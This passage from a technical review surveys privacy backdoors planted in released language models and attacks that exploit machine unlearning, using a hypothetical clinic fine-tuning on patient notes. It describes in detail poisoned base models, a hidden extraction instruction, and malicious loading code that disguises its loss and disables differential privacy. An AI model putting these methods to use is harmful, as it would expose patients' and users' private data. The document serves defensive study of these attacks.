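The attacker sees only the finished model, perhaps thousands of steps later, so no other example may change the unit in the meantime. The trap therefore has to switch itself off. After it captures an input x̂, the sum w·x + b for any later input x falls by

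ηg(x̂·x + 1).

In the example, ηg is 0.4. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, x̂·x can't be negative, so the sum falls by at least 0.4 for every input. If the sum was at most 0.4 for every input before, the unit is now off for the rest of training.

The attacker uses the bias to control how often the trap activates. At least one training example should activate it, but two examples in the same batch should almost never both do so, because the attacker would then recover a mixture of the two. For a clinic that trains on 20,000 notes in batches of 32, the trap should respond to more than 0.005% of notes and far fewer than 3%. That range is wide, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of the data.

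A trap fails if g is negative, because the unit then opens further and later examples mix with the captured one. In the simple version of the design, this happens about once in every C traps for a classifier with C classes, when the model labels the captured example correctly, so the paper's abstract is too strong in claiming "guaranteed success". Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a small network and trained it on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, even perfectly tuned traps should capture only about 58 images. Most of the recovered images they show are indistinguishable from the originals.

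Text needs more work because simple traps would each catch a single word, with different traps catching words from different sentences. The team added features that mark each token's sequence and position, so that a group of traps fires together on one whole input. They made room by removing some of the original features and layers from two existing models, the image model ViT and text model BERT. They recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples across several tasks and report minimal impact on the models' usefulness.

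An attacker needs white-box access to read a trap, so the attack would work against the clinic only if the clinic released its fine-tuned weights. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr could determine with 100% accuracy whether an example was in the fine-tuning data, and they recovered whole inputs from simple models. They also attacked models trained with differential privacy. But they tested only fully fine-tuned classifiers, so their results are limited evidence about a text-generating model that the victim fine-tuned with LoRA.

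Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, extended the idea to text generation, but with a different attacker, who runs the central server in federated learning and gives participants a corrupted adapter, a small trainable module attached to a frozen model. The main obstacle was that language-model training usually relies on Adam or AdamW, optimizers that base each step on a running record of earlier gradients, so the final weights mix many examples. They solve this by giving each training sample its own unit and ensuring that the unit changes only once. In tests with BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 on four datasets, they reconstructed 59% to 79% of the samples with high similarity in meaning. They report no loss of usefulness, and the attack also works when the server sees only the sum of the participants' updates.

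Rashid and colleagues extracted text from poisoned generative language models before Shi and colleagues wrote that earlier privacy backdoors did not extend to such models. Shi and colleagues' statement is true of data traps but not of privacy backdoors in general.

### Changing the loss on chosen records

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a different paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, start from a list of candidate records and want to learn which of them the victim trains on. Before release, their attacker trains the language model to minimize

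α · L(θ; D*) + (1 − α) · L(θ; D_target).

Here D* is ordinary text, D_target is the list of candidates, and α, set to 0.75, balances the two average losses. The first term keeps the model useful, and the second makes it memorize every candidate.

This can work even though the released model has memorized all the candidates equally well, which looks like the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues warned against. The victim fine-tunes the model afterwards, which reinforces its memorization of the candidates in the victim's data, while its memorization of the others gradually fades.

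For CLIP, a family of models that link images with text, the team instead raised the loss on the candidates. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this increased the true-positive rate from 18.8% to 50.3% at a 1% false-positive rate. Raising the loss helped much less on language models, and the team leaves the reason open. Rashid and colleagues later made the method work on language models by raising the loss on damaged copies of the records instead of the originals.

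The main language experiments used GPT-Neo-125M, a small model, with Wikipedia text and 1,000 inserted records of personal details. The table gives the true-positive rate at 1% false positives under different training methods and restrictions on the service.

| What the victim does | Honest base model | Poisoned base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Adds noise to the word representations during training | 4.8% | 72.5% |
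| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Serves the model at 8-bit precision | 4.9% | 69.6% |
| Serves the model at 4-bit precision | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| Returns only the five highest log probabilities | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Watermarks the output | 4.8% | 71.3% |

Only the 4-bit settings and 8-bit QLoRA kept the rate at or below 15%, and they made the model somewhat worse. Serving the model at 4-bit precision, for example, raised its loss on held-out text from 3.19 to 3.58. In the preprint, Wen and colleagues also report that the attack stayed strong after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, so a victim can't rely on long training to remove the poison.

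The poisoning also worked on records that the attacker had not targeted. On other personal records from the same source, the true-positive rate was 66.4%. (The paper prints this as "0.664%", but its comparison figures are also fractions with a stray percent sign.) *Forget to Flourish* left open whether untargeted records would leak, which matters to the clinic because an attacker might have only a few of the patients' notes. However, the untargeted records closely resembled the targeted ones, so more varied real notes might leak less.

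One experiment used ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, and 150 invented records that each link a fake patient to a rare disease. Poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 56.0% to 91.0%, compared with 2.4% to 93.3% in the preprint. The rate with poisoning was similar in both versions, but the rate without poisoning was more than twenty times lower in the preprint, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the team set up the baseline.

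The attack appears stealthy by the usual measures. After fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary text was 3.19 with either base model. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned model averaged 54.5% on six standard benchmarks, down from 55.9%, although it lost more than 3 points on two of them.

Rashid and colleagues found that the same method worked no better than using an unpoisoned model on Llama-2. The two results are hard to reconcile fully, but Wen and colleagues repeated each inserted record ten times. Repetition gives the victim's training more chances to refresh the model's memory of a record, and the attack depends on this. A clinic's notes would rarely repeat word for word, so the near-perfect scores probably overstate the danger to a clinic.

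### Starting the victim closer to memorization

An attacker can also poison a model without any candidate records. *PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker has texts from the same domain as the victim's data, but no records in common with it. The attacker chooses how far the model learns this domain before release, then publishes the model with ordinary-looking advice on fine-tuning.

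How the attacker alters the base model depends on how the victim decides when to stop training. If the victim trains for a fixed number of passes over the data, the attacker trains the model on the victim's domain in advance. The model then has little of the domain's general style left to learn, so the victim's training mostly makes it memorize individual records. If the victim instead stops when the model reaches a certain quality, the attacker shrinks some of the model's weights so that it starts out worse. The victim then needs more passes to reach that quality, so the model trains on each record more times.

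If the published advice is to use a particular kind of adapter, the attacker can also attach one, freeze it and train the rest of the model around it. The victim's new adapter then starts in a model that already fits the domain.

The experiments used three sizes of GPT-2, up to 774 million weights, on Enron company emails, PubMed medical abstracts and text from the Penn Treebank, which the paper uses as financial text. With adapters on the smallest model, the true-positive rate at 0.01% false positives rose from 0.30% to 2.40% on the emails, from 0.52% to 68.33% on the medical abstracts and from 2.58% to 92.84% on the Treebank. The victim trained for 20 passes, which is many for private text, and the attacker had as much text from the domain as the victim.

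With LoRA, poisoning raised the rate on the medical abstracts from 0.38% to 22.35%. LoRA is therefore less appealing as a protection, because it freezes the weights that the attacker has poisoned. With full fine-tuning, the rate was already 73.04% without poisoning, and poisoning raised it to 99.95%.

Most of the advantage depends on the reference-model test, which here uses a reference model that the attacker trains on the texts from the domain. With the plain loss test, the AUC on the emails rose only from 55.0% to at most 55.6%. Someone without such texts would therefore learn little more from querying the poisoned model than from querying an unpoisoned one.

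To check stealth, Liu and colleagues tested whether the released model shows signs of having memorized the victim's data. It can show few, because it was never trained on that data. Prior training on the domain also improved the victim's finished model, lowering its perplexity on the emails from 19.84 to 17.19. A clinic would find such a base model attractive because it already handles medical text well. The version that initially performs worse is easier to spot for that reason.

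They also built a stealthier version by restoring part of the model to its honest state. They say this version still increases the risk, but not all of their results agree. With adapters on the medical abstracts, it gave an AUC of 60.7%, compared with 75.3% for the honest model.

Strong weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, did not stop the attack. When the model was fine-tuned on the emails with LoRA, the AUC still rose from 73.5% to 92.7%. Removing repeated passages from the victim's data reduced the leak, but the poisoned model with heavy removal still leaked more than the unpoisoned model with no removal.

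In a separate test, the attacker's texts were the victim's own emails with the sensitive details masked. The poisoned model exposed three email addresses that the unpoisoned model did not, even with differential privacy. A hospital that publishes de-identified notes and later trains on the originals would give an attacker the same opportunity.

### A hidden instruction to repeat the training data

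The attacks by Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mainly determine whether records the attacker already holds were in the fine-tuning data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovers text the attacker has never seen, using only the model's written replies.

A fine-tuning example for a chat model consists of a query and an answer. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it on a public set of such examples and also trains it to follow a special instruction, which asks for a training query that begins with a given word. The correct response is a real query from the public set, or a refusal if none begins with that word. After the victim fine-tunes the model on private examples, the attacker gives the same instruction, and the model produces queries from the private set.

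The instruction switches to data that didn't exist when the attacker created it. This happens because several common training frameworks, by default, calculate the loss on the query as well as the answer, so the model learns to predict what users write. Normally this knowledge affects only text in the user's turn. The hidden instruction makes the model use this knowledge in its replies, so when fine-tuning changes what the model expects users to write, the replies change too.

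A measurement by Zhang and colleagues supports this account. For queries beginning with "Please", they compared the distribution of next words in the model's replies with the distribution it had learned to predict in users' queries. Poisoning reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.61 to 0.11.

The tests used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The private data were 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a general instruction dataset, or a finance dataset, and almost none of their queries appeared in the attacker's data. The attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the victim's queries word for word without knowing which opening words they used. With that knowledge and many more attempts, the figure reached 94.9% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries from the poisoned model and 5% to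 9% from an unpoisoned one.

Success on this scale takes many requests. The attacker tried 50 to 300 common opening words and sampled 2,000 replies for each, for a total of 100,000 to 600,000 replies. The 94.9% result took about a million replies. A small clinic that monitored its traffic would probably notice. Many replies are invented or only partly correct, so the attacker uses repetition as a clue, assuming a memorized query will come up more often than an invented one.

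The attack leaks queries rather than answers. If each of the clinic's examples pairs a doctor's rough notes with a finished visit note, the query is the rough notes, which contain the patient's details.

Poisoning left general ability intact. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with or without poisoning, and the poisoned model was slightly better at following instructions. A user could still look for the backdoor by asking for training data in similar words. When the backdoor was a natural-sounding instruction, a paraphrase recovered 26.7% of the queries from the poisoned model and 4.6% from an unpoisoned one, a difference that would reveal the attack. But when Zhang and colleagues used a meaningless phrase instead, the paraphrase recovered only 6.2%, while the phrase itself still recovered 35.9%.

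Training for longer made the leak worse, because the model memorized more of the private data without losing the hidden instruction. The paper also reports that the attack survives LoRA, lower-precision weights and later safety training. Differential privacy stopped most of the leak but made the model much less accurate. The explanation suggests that calculating the loss on the answers alone would be a defence that reduces accuracy less. This would keep the model from memorizing the queries the attack depends on, although patient details in the answers could still leak in other ways.

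The paper cites a further test on mathematics problems as evidence that the private data need not resemble the attacker's. Every figure in the table for that test is identical to the corresponding figure for the finance data, probably because of a copying error. The test of differential privacy also used mathematics problems, and without differential privacy an average of 50.9% of each reply matched a real query. The claim may well be right, but that test did not include a model that had not been tampered with for comparison.

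### Malicious code that comes with the model

Some models on Hugging Face need their own code to run, and the user executes it when loading the weights. Li and colleagues, in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, hide their attack in this code. The attacker can leave the weights unchanged, so such a model is not a poisoned base model in the sense used so far, but the victim downloads it in the same way.

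The attacker's code runs during fine-tuning and looks for tokens that fit the pattern of a password, an access key or an identity number. It assigns each secret it finds a number and trains the model to return the secret when given that number. It repeats this step during training because the model would otherwise not retain a secret that appears only once. After the clinic opens its service, the attacker submits the numbers one by one. Each reply includes a check code calculated from the secret, so the attacker can tell real secrets from ones the model made up.

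The extra training would normally show up as a higher loss. The code adds a term whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not, so the victim sees an ordinary loss curve while the gradient changes the weights.

Malicious code could more simply send the patient notes to the attacker over the internet. Li and colleagues assume that the victim trains on a machine with no outside connection, so the secrets can only get out through the finished model. Their attack matters most to organisations that isolate their training to protect privacy.

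They planted invented secrets in programming, medical and email data, making up about 0.37% of the tokens. With Llama-3.2-3B and LoRA, the attacker recovered, character for character, 98.4% of the secrets in the programming data, 100% in the medical data and 99.1% in the emails. Performance on the victim's task fell by 1.0% to 2.9%. Results were similar on larger Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and with QLoRA, recovery on the medical data was still 90.4%. But capacity is limited, and when more secrets raised the share to 0.68%, recovery fell to 66.9% on the 3-billion-weight model and 84.8% on the 8-billion-weight one.

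The recovery test used invented secrets. In a separate test on real emails, the code located 98.9% of the sensitive passages, and about 84% of the passages it flagged were actually sensitive. The team did not combine the two tests, but together the results make it plausible that the attack would work on real data.

Li and colleagues also tried the method of Zhang and colleagues on the planted secrets and recovered none. This result may partly reflect their measure, which counts a success only if the check code is also correct, because the older attack cannot produce a check code. The older attack is also designed to recover whole queries, while theirs picks out short random strings.

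Neither four automatic code scanners nor 30 reviews by two AI models flagged the attacker's code. Training took 13.8% longer, which a user would hardly notice without a normal run for comparison. A filter on the service's output blocked 77% of the replies when the secrets were in plain text, but only 6% after the attacker disguised them. Differential privacy reduced recovery of the secrets to zero, but the attacker's code could switch it off. The surest defence is to refuse to run program files from a stranger, but nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such files.

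### What each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker must know or control beforehand | Access after fine-tuning | What leaks | Setup includes a later deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | Rough distribution of the victim's inputs | The finished weights, or queries for membership | Dozens of whole training examples, and membership | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Similar text, and control of the federated server | The combined weight updates | 59–79% of training samples | No |
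| Wen and colleagues | The candidate records | Loss or token probabilities | Membership, including for similar records | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Similar text, and ideally the victim's training method | Loss on submitted text | Membership, and some text | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Common opening words from public data | Generated text | Up to 76.3% of training queries | No |
| Li and colleagues | The format of the secrets, and a victim who runs the supplied code | Generated text | Over 98% of planted secrets | No |

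For the clinic, the access column matters most, because a service that returns only text rules out the membership tests in their published form and the data traps that need the finished weights. The hidden instruction and the malicious code still work, and they require the least knowledge of individual patients. The attacker in Rashid and colleagues' paper can also extract text through replies alone, but has to know how each record begins.

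All six setups end when the attacker reads the weights or queries the fine-tuned model, and the victim never unlearns anything. So they don't show whether unlearning a patient's notes would remove a copy captured in a data trap, or stop a hidden instruction from retrieving the notes.

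## How unlearning exposes records even when the base model is honest

Unlearning can leak records even when nobody has tampered with the base model. Suppose the clinic started with such a model and later unlearned one patient's 40 notes. An outsider who kept the model's old answers can compare them with the new ones, and the differences point to the notes that the clinic removed. The updated model may also reveal more about the patients whose notes remain than it did before.

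The risk to retained records matters more here because it affects everyone who did not ask for deletion. But research on deleted records came first, and later attacks on retained records use its method of comparing two versions of a model. None of the experiments below used a poisoned base model.

### Finding out which record the provider deleted

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of what this comparison reveals. The ordinary loss test fails on a model that generalizes well, because the loss is nearly as low on new records as on training records. The attacker in the paper instead measures how much the output probabilities for a record changed between the two versions. They should change more for a record the provider has just removed than for most others.

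This attack beat the ordinary test in several cases across five real-world datasets, especially on models that generalize well. It also worked when the provider deleted a group of records together, and when it added some records while deleting others. So a clinic can't rely on monthly batches to hide one patient's deletion.

The attacker must already hold the record and learns only that it was in the data and was later removed. This can still harm the person who asked for privacy.

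### Rebuilding the deleted text

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, extract the deleted text itself. The provider in their setup uses exact unlearning, which many researchers consider the safest kind. The attacker knows the beginning of each deleted record, by default the first half, and can get next-token probabilities from both the original and the unlearned model.

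The attack treats the original model as a blend of the updated model and the deleted text. Let p_before and p_after be the two models' probabilities for the next token, and q its probability in the deleted text. Wu and colleagues assume that

p_before ∝ p_after^(1−λ) · q^λ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training on the deleted text. Solving for q gives, up to a constant,

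log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after), with w = 1/λ.

The attacker starts from the updated model's prediction and exaggerates how the original model's prediction differs from it. With w = 2, each token's score is p_before² / p_after. Suppose that after "diagnosed with", the original model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.40 and "lupus" 0.30, while the updated model gives them 0.45 and 0.05 (invented numbers). "Asthma" scores 0.16/0.45, or about 0.36, and "lupus" scores 0.09/0.05, or 1.8. The attacker therefore picks "lupus", even though "asthma" is more likely under both models.

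The division can also give high scores to nonsense tokens that are very unlikely under both models, so the attacker ignores any token whose probability under the original model is less than 1/100,000 of the top token's.

The tests deleted 10% of the training text. The table gives the share of deleted records that the attacker completed exactly.

| Model | Deleted text | Updated model only | Original model only | Both models |
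|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | BBC news | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | Invented author biographies | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Phi-1.5 | Biology papers | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | BBC news | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Invented author biographies | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Biology papers | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Someone who only has access to the model after the deletion recovers almost nothing, so exact unlearning protects the patient in that case. It fails against an attacker who kept access to the original model. That attacker could already extract a good deal before the deletion, and can extract more afterward. The difference between the last two columns shows this increase, which is large for Phi-1.5 and modest for the bigger model.

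Wu and colleagues also tested a case similar to the clinic's. They generated synthetic patient notes and gave the attacker limited details such as a name, a birth date or a visit date. The attacker completed none of the deleted notes using the updated model alone, 14.0% using the original alone and 21.0% using both.

If the provider publishes its weights, the attacker can keep the old download. If it offers only a web service, Wu and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have saved probabilities from an earlier extraction attempt. That is hard to rely on because the attack needs the original model's probabilities at every step of the new text. The saved ones cover only text the attacker generated before, so they are missing once the reconstruction differs from that text.

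*TRACE* (2026) removes the need for a known opening, but its main version requires the weights of both models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In many models, approximate unlearning changes only the embeddings of tokens that occur in the forget set, so comparing the two sets of weights gives the attacker a list of the deleted words. The attacker then builds sentences from this list, one token at a time, and ranks each partial sentence x by

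score(x) = (PPL_after(x) − PPL_before(x)) / PPL_before(x)^A.

PPL is perplexity, and the exponent A grows with the length of x. A sentence scores well if it was probable under the original model and became improbable after unlearning. Because A grows, the search can keep odd-looking openings at first but requires fluent text later.

With Llama-2-7B and eight deleted records at a time, *TRACE* recovered 90% to 96% of the records exactly, across six approximate unlearning methods and two datasets. With 128 records, it still recovered 71% to 74%. The records were mostly single sentences or short question-answer pairs, which are easier to assemble than a full clinical note.

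A weaker version of the attack uses only the token probabilities of the two models and searches the whole vocabulary. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, exact recovery fell from 76% with the weights to 55% without them. A clinic that never publishes its weights faces at most this version, and can avoid it by returning only text. Fine-tuning with LoRA would probably also spoil the word list, because LoRA usually leaves the embeddings frozen.

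The two papers' results seem to conflict on which kind of unlearning is safer. When the *TRACE* experiments replaced approximate unlearning with retraining, exact recovery on TinyLlama fell from 51% to 5%. Wu and colleagues found that having both models raised recovery of the biographies from 7.0% to 12.0% under exact unlearning, but to 9.0% at most under six approximate methods. The two attacks work best under different conditions. Wu and colleagues' formula needs an updated model that still predicts text well, and most of the approximate methods had badly damaged the model. *TRACE* benefits from a small, targeted update because the changed weights then relate directly to the deleted text, whereas retraining also changes the weights for many other reasons.

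### The privacy onion effect

Removing some patients' records from a model can make the remaining patients' records less safe, even if the attacker never saw the original version. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a provider removes the records that leak most and retrains on the rest.

They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and used the likelihood-ratio attack. This attack trains many models on random halves of the data, so each image is in the training set of about half the models. For each image, it estimates the typical confidence of models trained with that image and of models trained without it, then checks which the target model's confidence fits better. They trained 200,000 models to measure how often the attack succeeds on each image. They removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models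 on subsets of the other 45,000 and attacked again.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of all members before the removal, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that would be kept. After the removal, it identified 0.6% of the kept images. A provider that tracked only the overall rate would see it fall from 1.5% to 0.6% and report an improvement, even though the attack now identified about six times as many of the kept images.

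Chance can't explain the result, because two independent sets of 100,000 models shared 4,974 of their 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset doesn't explain it either, since removing 5,000 random images barely changed the attack's success. The remaining images stayed just as exposed when the team replaced the removed ones with 5,000 randomly labeled images from a different dataset, so the cause isn't that removing unusual images frees a model's limited room to memorize others.

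The remaining explanation is that similar records make one another harder to detect. Suppose two of the clinic's patients have the same rare disease. While the first patient's notes are in the data, the model predicts the vocabulary of the disease fairly well whether or not it also trained on the second patient's notes, so including them makes little difference to its output. Once the clinic deletes the first patient's notes, the second patient's notes are the only source of that knowledge, and their presence becomes easy to detect.

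Carlini and colleagues tested this on ten images that had become much more exposed. They measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect success. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing just the 25 most influential images for each target raised it by 0.22, more than half the increase from removing all 5,000. For ten randomly chosen images, the same procedure raised the advantage by only 0.08. So a deletion mostly affects a few records that resemble the deleted ones.

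According to the paper, an attacker might exploit this by choosing which records to delete. At the clinic, an outsider could do this only by controlling the notes of patients similar to the target, which is unlikely. A more realistic worry is that people with unusual records have the most reason to ask for deletion, and deleting their records exposes the next most unusual ones.

Exact unlearning does not prevent this exposure. These experiments retrained the models without the removed images, so the deletion was complete, and the absence of the deleted records exposed the others.

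### Email addresses that surface after a deletion

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in language models. They inserted email addresses from the Enron company archive into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned models on the result, mainly GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights). To extract addresses, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from ordinary web pages and searched its replies for addresses from the training data. The attack requires no knowledge of the records and uses only generated text, so it would work against a service that returns nothing else.

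For the deletion test, the team removed every address the model had produced, fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. The team repeated this process until the prompts produced no more addresses, which took four rounds. Other prompts, or a different way of choosing tokens, might have produced more.

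Because training involves chance, any retrained model might produce a slightly different set of addresses. To check for this, the team trained five more models without removing anything. The models trained after a removal revealed more unique addresses than each of these five. The original model had also given the newly exposed addresses lower perplexity than addresses that never surfaced, so they were probably already close to extractable, and the deletion made them so.

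Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Borkar and colleagues found this by looking for individual addresses that had not appeared before. In the image experiments, Carlini and colleagues averaged over tens of thousands of images and found that random removal did not change the average, but an average can stay the same while some records become safer and others less safe.

In 41 of 45 comparisons in the same paper, adding addresses to the training data made those already there easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5. This suggests that removing some addresses would make many of the others leak less. So although the deletion experiment shows that a deletion can expose particular people, it is weak evidence that deletions increase the total leak from the remaining data.

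Borkar and colleagues also found that some addresses the model did not output soon after training on them became extractable after it trained on other text with similar names. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stayed hidden. Many approximate unlearning methods combine gradient ascent on the forget set with more training on retained records. This extra training might make addresses extractable in the same way, but the researchers tested only exact unlearning.

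### Whether more correct guesses mean a bigger leak

Fu and colleagues studied the retained records as a group. They first tested an image classifier before and after unlearning with ML-Leaks, an older membership test that uses one model at a time. On CIFAR-10, the test labelled 80.27% of the retained images as members before the provider retrained the model and 90.87% afterwards. (Another table in the paper gives 92.87% for the same case.) They concluded that unlearning made the retained images more vulnerable.

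The percentages do not establish whether unlearning exposes records, because they are true-positive rates and the paper gives no false-positive rate for either. If ML-Leaks wrongly labelled 30% of unseen images as members before unlearning and 41% afterwards, it would be flagging more images of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

Other measurements in the paper suggest a real but smaller change. The gap between the model's accuracy on retained images and on unseen ones grew from 24.21 to 26.43 percentage points after unlearning. The distance between the model's average outputs for the two groups also grew, from 0.03 to 0.05. Membership tests exploit this kind of gap, so the retained images probably became somewhat easier to identify. But a 2.2-point increase in the accuracy gap gives little support for a 10.6-point rise in exposure.

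The TC-UMIA attack uses the model from both before and after unlearning. For each record, it takes the probability each version assigns to the correct label, and a small neural network uses the pair to classify the record as deleted, retained or unseen. The probability should fall from high to low for a deleted record, stay high for a retained one, and stay low for an unseen one. The attacker trains this network on imitation models, so the attacker doesn't need the provider's training data.

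Here the paper does report results at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%, at which random guessing would identify 5% of retained records. After retraining, TC-UMIA identified the following shares of those records.

| Model | Data | Retained records identified |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet (200 types of object) | 99.97% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 (100 types of object) | 44.33% |
| ResNet-18 | CINIC-10 (10 types of object) | 12.67% |
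| Pythia-70M | Film reviews | 26.59% |
| Pythia-70M | Newsgroup posts | 9.73% |

Except on TinyImageNet, these are the lowest rates for any of the three groups, because the attack often mistakes deleted and unseen records for retained ones. Pythia-70M is a language model, but here it only classified texts. It is also very small by current standards. It classified 99% of the retained film reviews correctly but only 46% of new ones, so it had mostly memorized its training reviews rather than learned patterns that apply to others.

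This kind of overfitting seems to drive the attack. TC-UMIA sorted 53% of records correctly when the original and updated CIFAR-10 models both overfitted strongly, and 38% when neither did, compared with 33% for guessing. The attack also lost little accuracy when the provider deleted only 0.1% or 0.5% of the training data. The clinic's deletion of 40 notes out of 20,000, or 0.2%, falls within that range. This result isn't necessarily alarming, because if the attack recognizes retained records mainly because the model has overfitted to them, it would do so after a deletion of almost any size.

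On CIFAR-10, the attack's score for retained images was 59% when the team deleted the 2% of records most vulnerable to membership inference, and 81% when it deleted the least vulnerable 2%. The onion effect would lead one to expect the opposite, but the score also depends on how well the attack separates retained images from deleted ones, so the comparison is not a clean test.

### How much the old version helps the attacker

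*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest way to separate the effect of deletion from the advantage of seeing two models. The attacker is a user who requests the deletion of some data and then queries both the original and updated models, as someone might do to check that the provider complied. The attacker wants to learn who else is in the training data.

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker computes

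Δ(x, y) = p_after(y | x) − p_before(y | x).

The model has memorized the retained images, so its confidence in them hardly changes. Its confidence in unseen images depends on general patterns, which shift when the training data change. To use invented numbers, confidence in a retained image might stay at 0.99 while confidence in an unseen one falls from 0.70 to 0.45. The attacker trains imitation models to learn the typical spread of Δ for each group, then assigns each new image to the group whose spread better fits its Δ.

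Xue and colleagues also give a theoretical account. They define the attacker's gain as

Gain = I(M; s_before, s_after) − I(M; s),

where M is membership, s is the output of one of the two models, and I measures how much the outputs reveal about M. A second observation can never reduce what the attacker knows, so the gain is at least zero for any pair of models. Their theorem says that it is positive exactly when the change in output differs between members and non-members, although their proof also needs the change to carry information that a single output lacks. This explains where an advantage can come from, but only an experiment can show how large it is.

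In the experiment, the provider removed 5% of the training images and retrained. The table shows how often the attacker correctly told retained images from unseen ones. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Data and model | Original model only | Updated model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
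| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, All-CNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

An attacker who sees only the updated model does 0.2 to 1.6 points better than one who sees only the original. An attacker who has both models gains another 8 to 13 points, so most of the added exposure comes from having both.

It is less clear that the second look helps because of the deletion. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points would also agree on memorized images and differ on unseen ones, so comparing them might help the attacker nearly as much. Borkar and colleagues trained extra models to check for this, but Xue and colleagues do not report such a test. Their ResNet-18 result on CIFAR-10 makes the concern more serious. After retraining without 5% of the images, the model's accuracy on unseen images fell from 81.3%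 to 67.1%, far more than losing so little data should cause. On SVHN, however, accuracy fell by about half a point and the combined attack still did much better, so a badly retrained model can't be the whole explanation.

If the leak comes from an attacker seeing a second version of the model, any routine update to the clinic's model could expose patients in a similar way, even if no one had asked for a deletion. The effect may be smaller at the clinic than in these tests, because the clinic would restart from the same downloaded weights each time, and its two models would have more in common than two image classifiers trained from scratch.

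### Why other studies find little or no harm

*UNO* (2025), which explained how erasing one record can damage others, found little sign that unlearning raises membership leakage. *PrivUn* (2026) found that forgetting spreads to related personal data, making that data harder to recover. Both results seem to contradict the onion effect, but differences in the attacker's access, the unlearning method and the model could explain much of the disagreement.

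Access matters because a test that queries only the updated model should find little added leakage on average. Xue and colleagues found rises of at most 1.6 points, and Carlini and colleagues also found little in their random-removal test. One study can therefore correctly report almost no added leakage to someone with only the updated model, while another correctly reports a large leak to someone who kept the old version. Averages also hide the effect on the few records that lost a close neighbour.

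The unlearning method may even reverse the direction of the effect. Retraining removes the deleted record, which makes a similar retained record stand out more. Gradient ascent can instead make both records less probable. A relative's notes with the same surname and address might then become harder to extract, which would match the finding in *PrivUn*, but the model would also get worse at predicting those notes. Raising the loss on nearby text sharpens memorization, as it does in the poisoning attacks, only if something else keeps the loss on the retained record low. Methods that also train on the retained records might do that.

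In experiments on images, Xue and colleagues found that their attack was generally less effective after approximate unlearning than after retraining. They attribute this to approximate methods doing more damage to performance on the retained data. Retraining kept accuracy on retained images at 100%, while gradient ascent lowered it to between 97.9% and 99.7%.

The type of model matters too. Xue and colleagues trained their classifiers for 200 passes, until the classifiers labelled every training image correctly. Organisations usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes. Fu and colleagues note that membership tests perform poorly on large language models because members and non-members share so many phrases, so these tests might miss a real increase in leakage. Extraction avoids this problem because an address in the model's output is evidence by itself, but it finds only the records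 that leak most.

These results make it unlikely that deleting one patient's records would leave the clinic's other patients more exposed in general. A patient whose notes closely resemble the deleted ones has more reason to worry, particularly if the clinic retrains, and an overall leak rate would not show her added risk. Carlini and colleagues argue that a privacy test is valid only for the exact dataset behind the model, so a clinic that tested its model before the deletion would have to test it again afterwards, patient by patient.

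## Whether a user's own unlearning can set off the leak

No published study seems to show a poisoned base model leaking retained records because its user unlearned something. Two narrow searches, limited to preprints, found none, but they could have missed one. The closest match was the attack by Rashid and colleagues, in which the victim fine-tunes the poisoned model and never unlearns anything.

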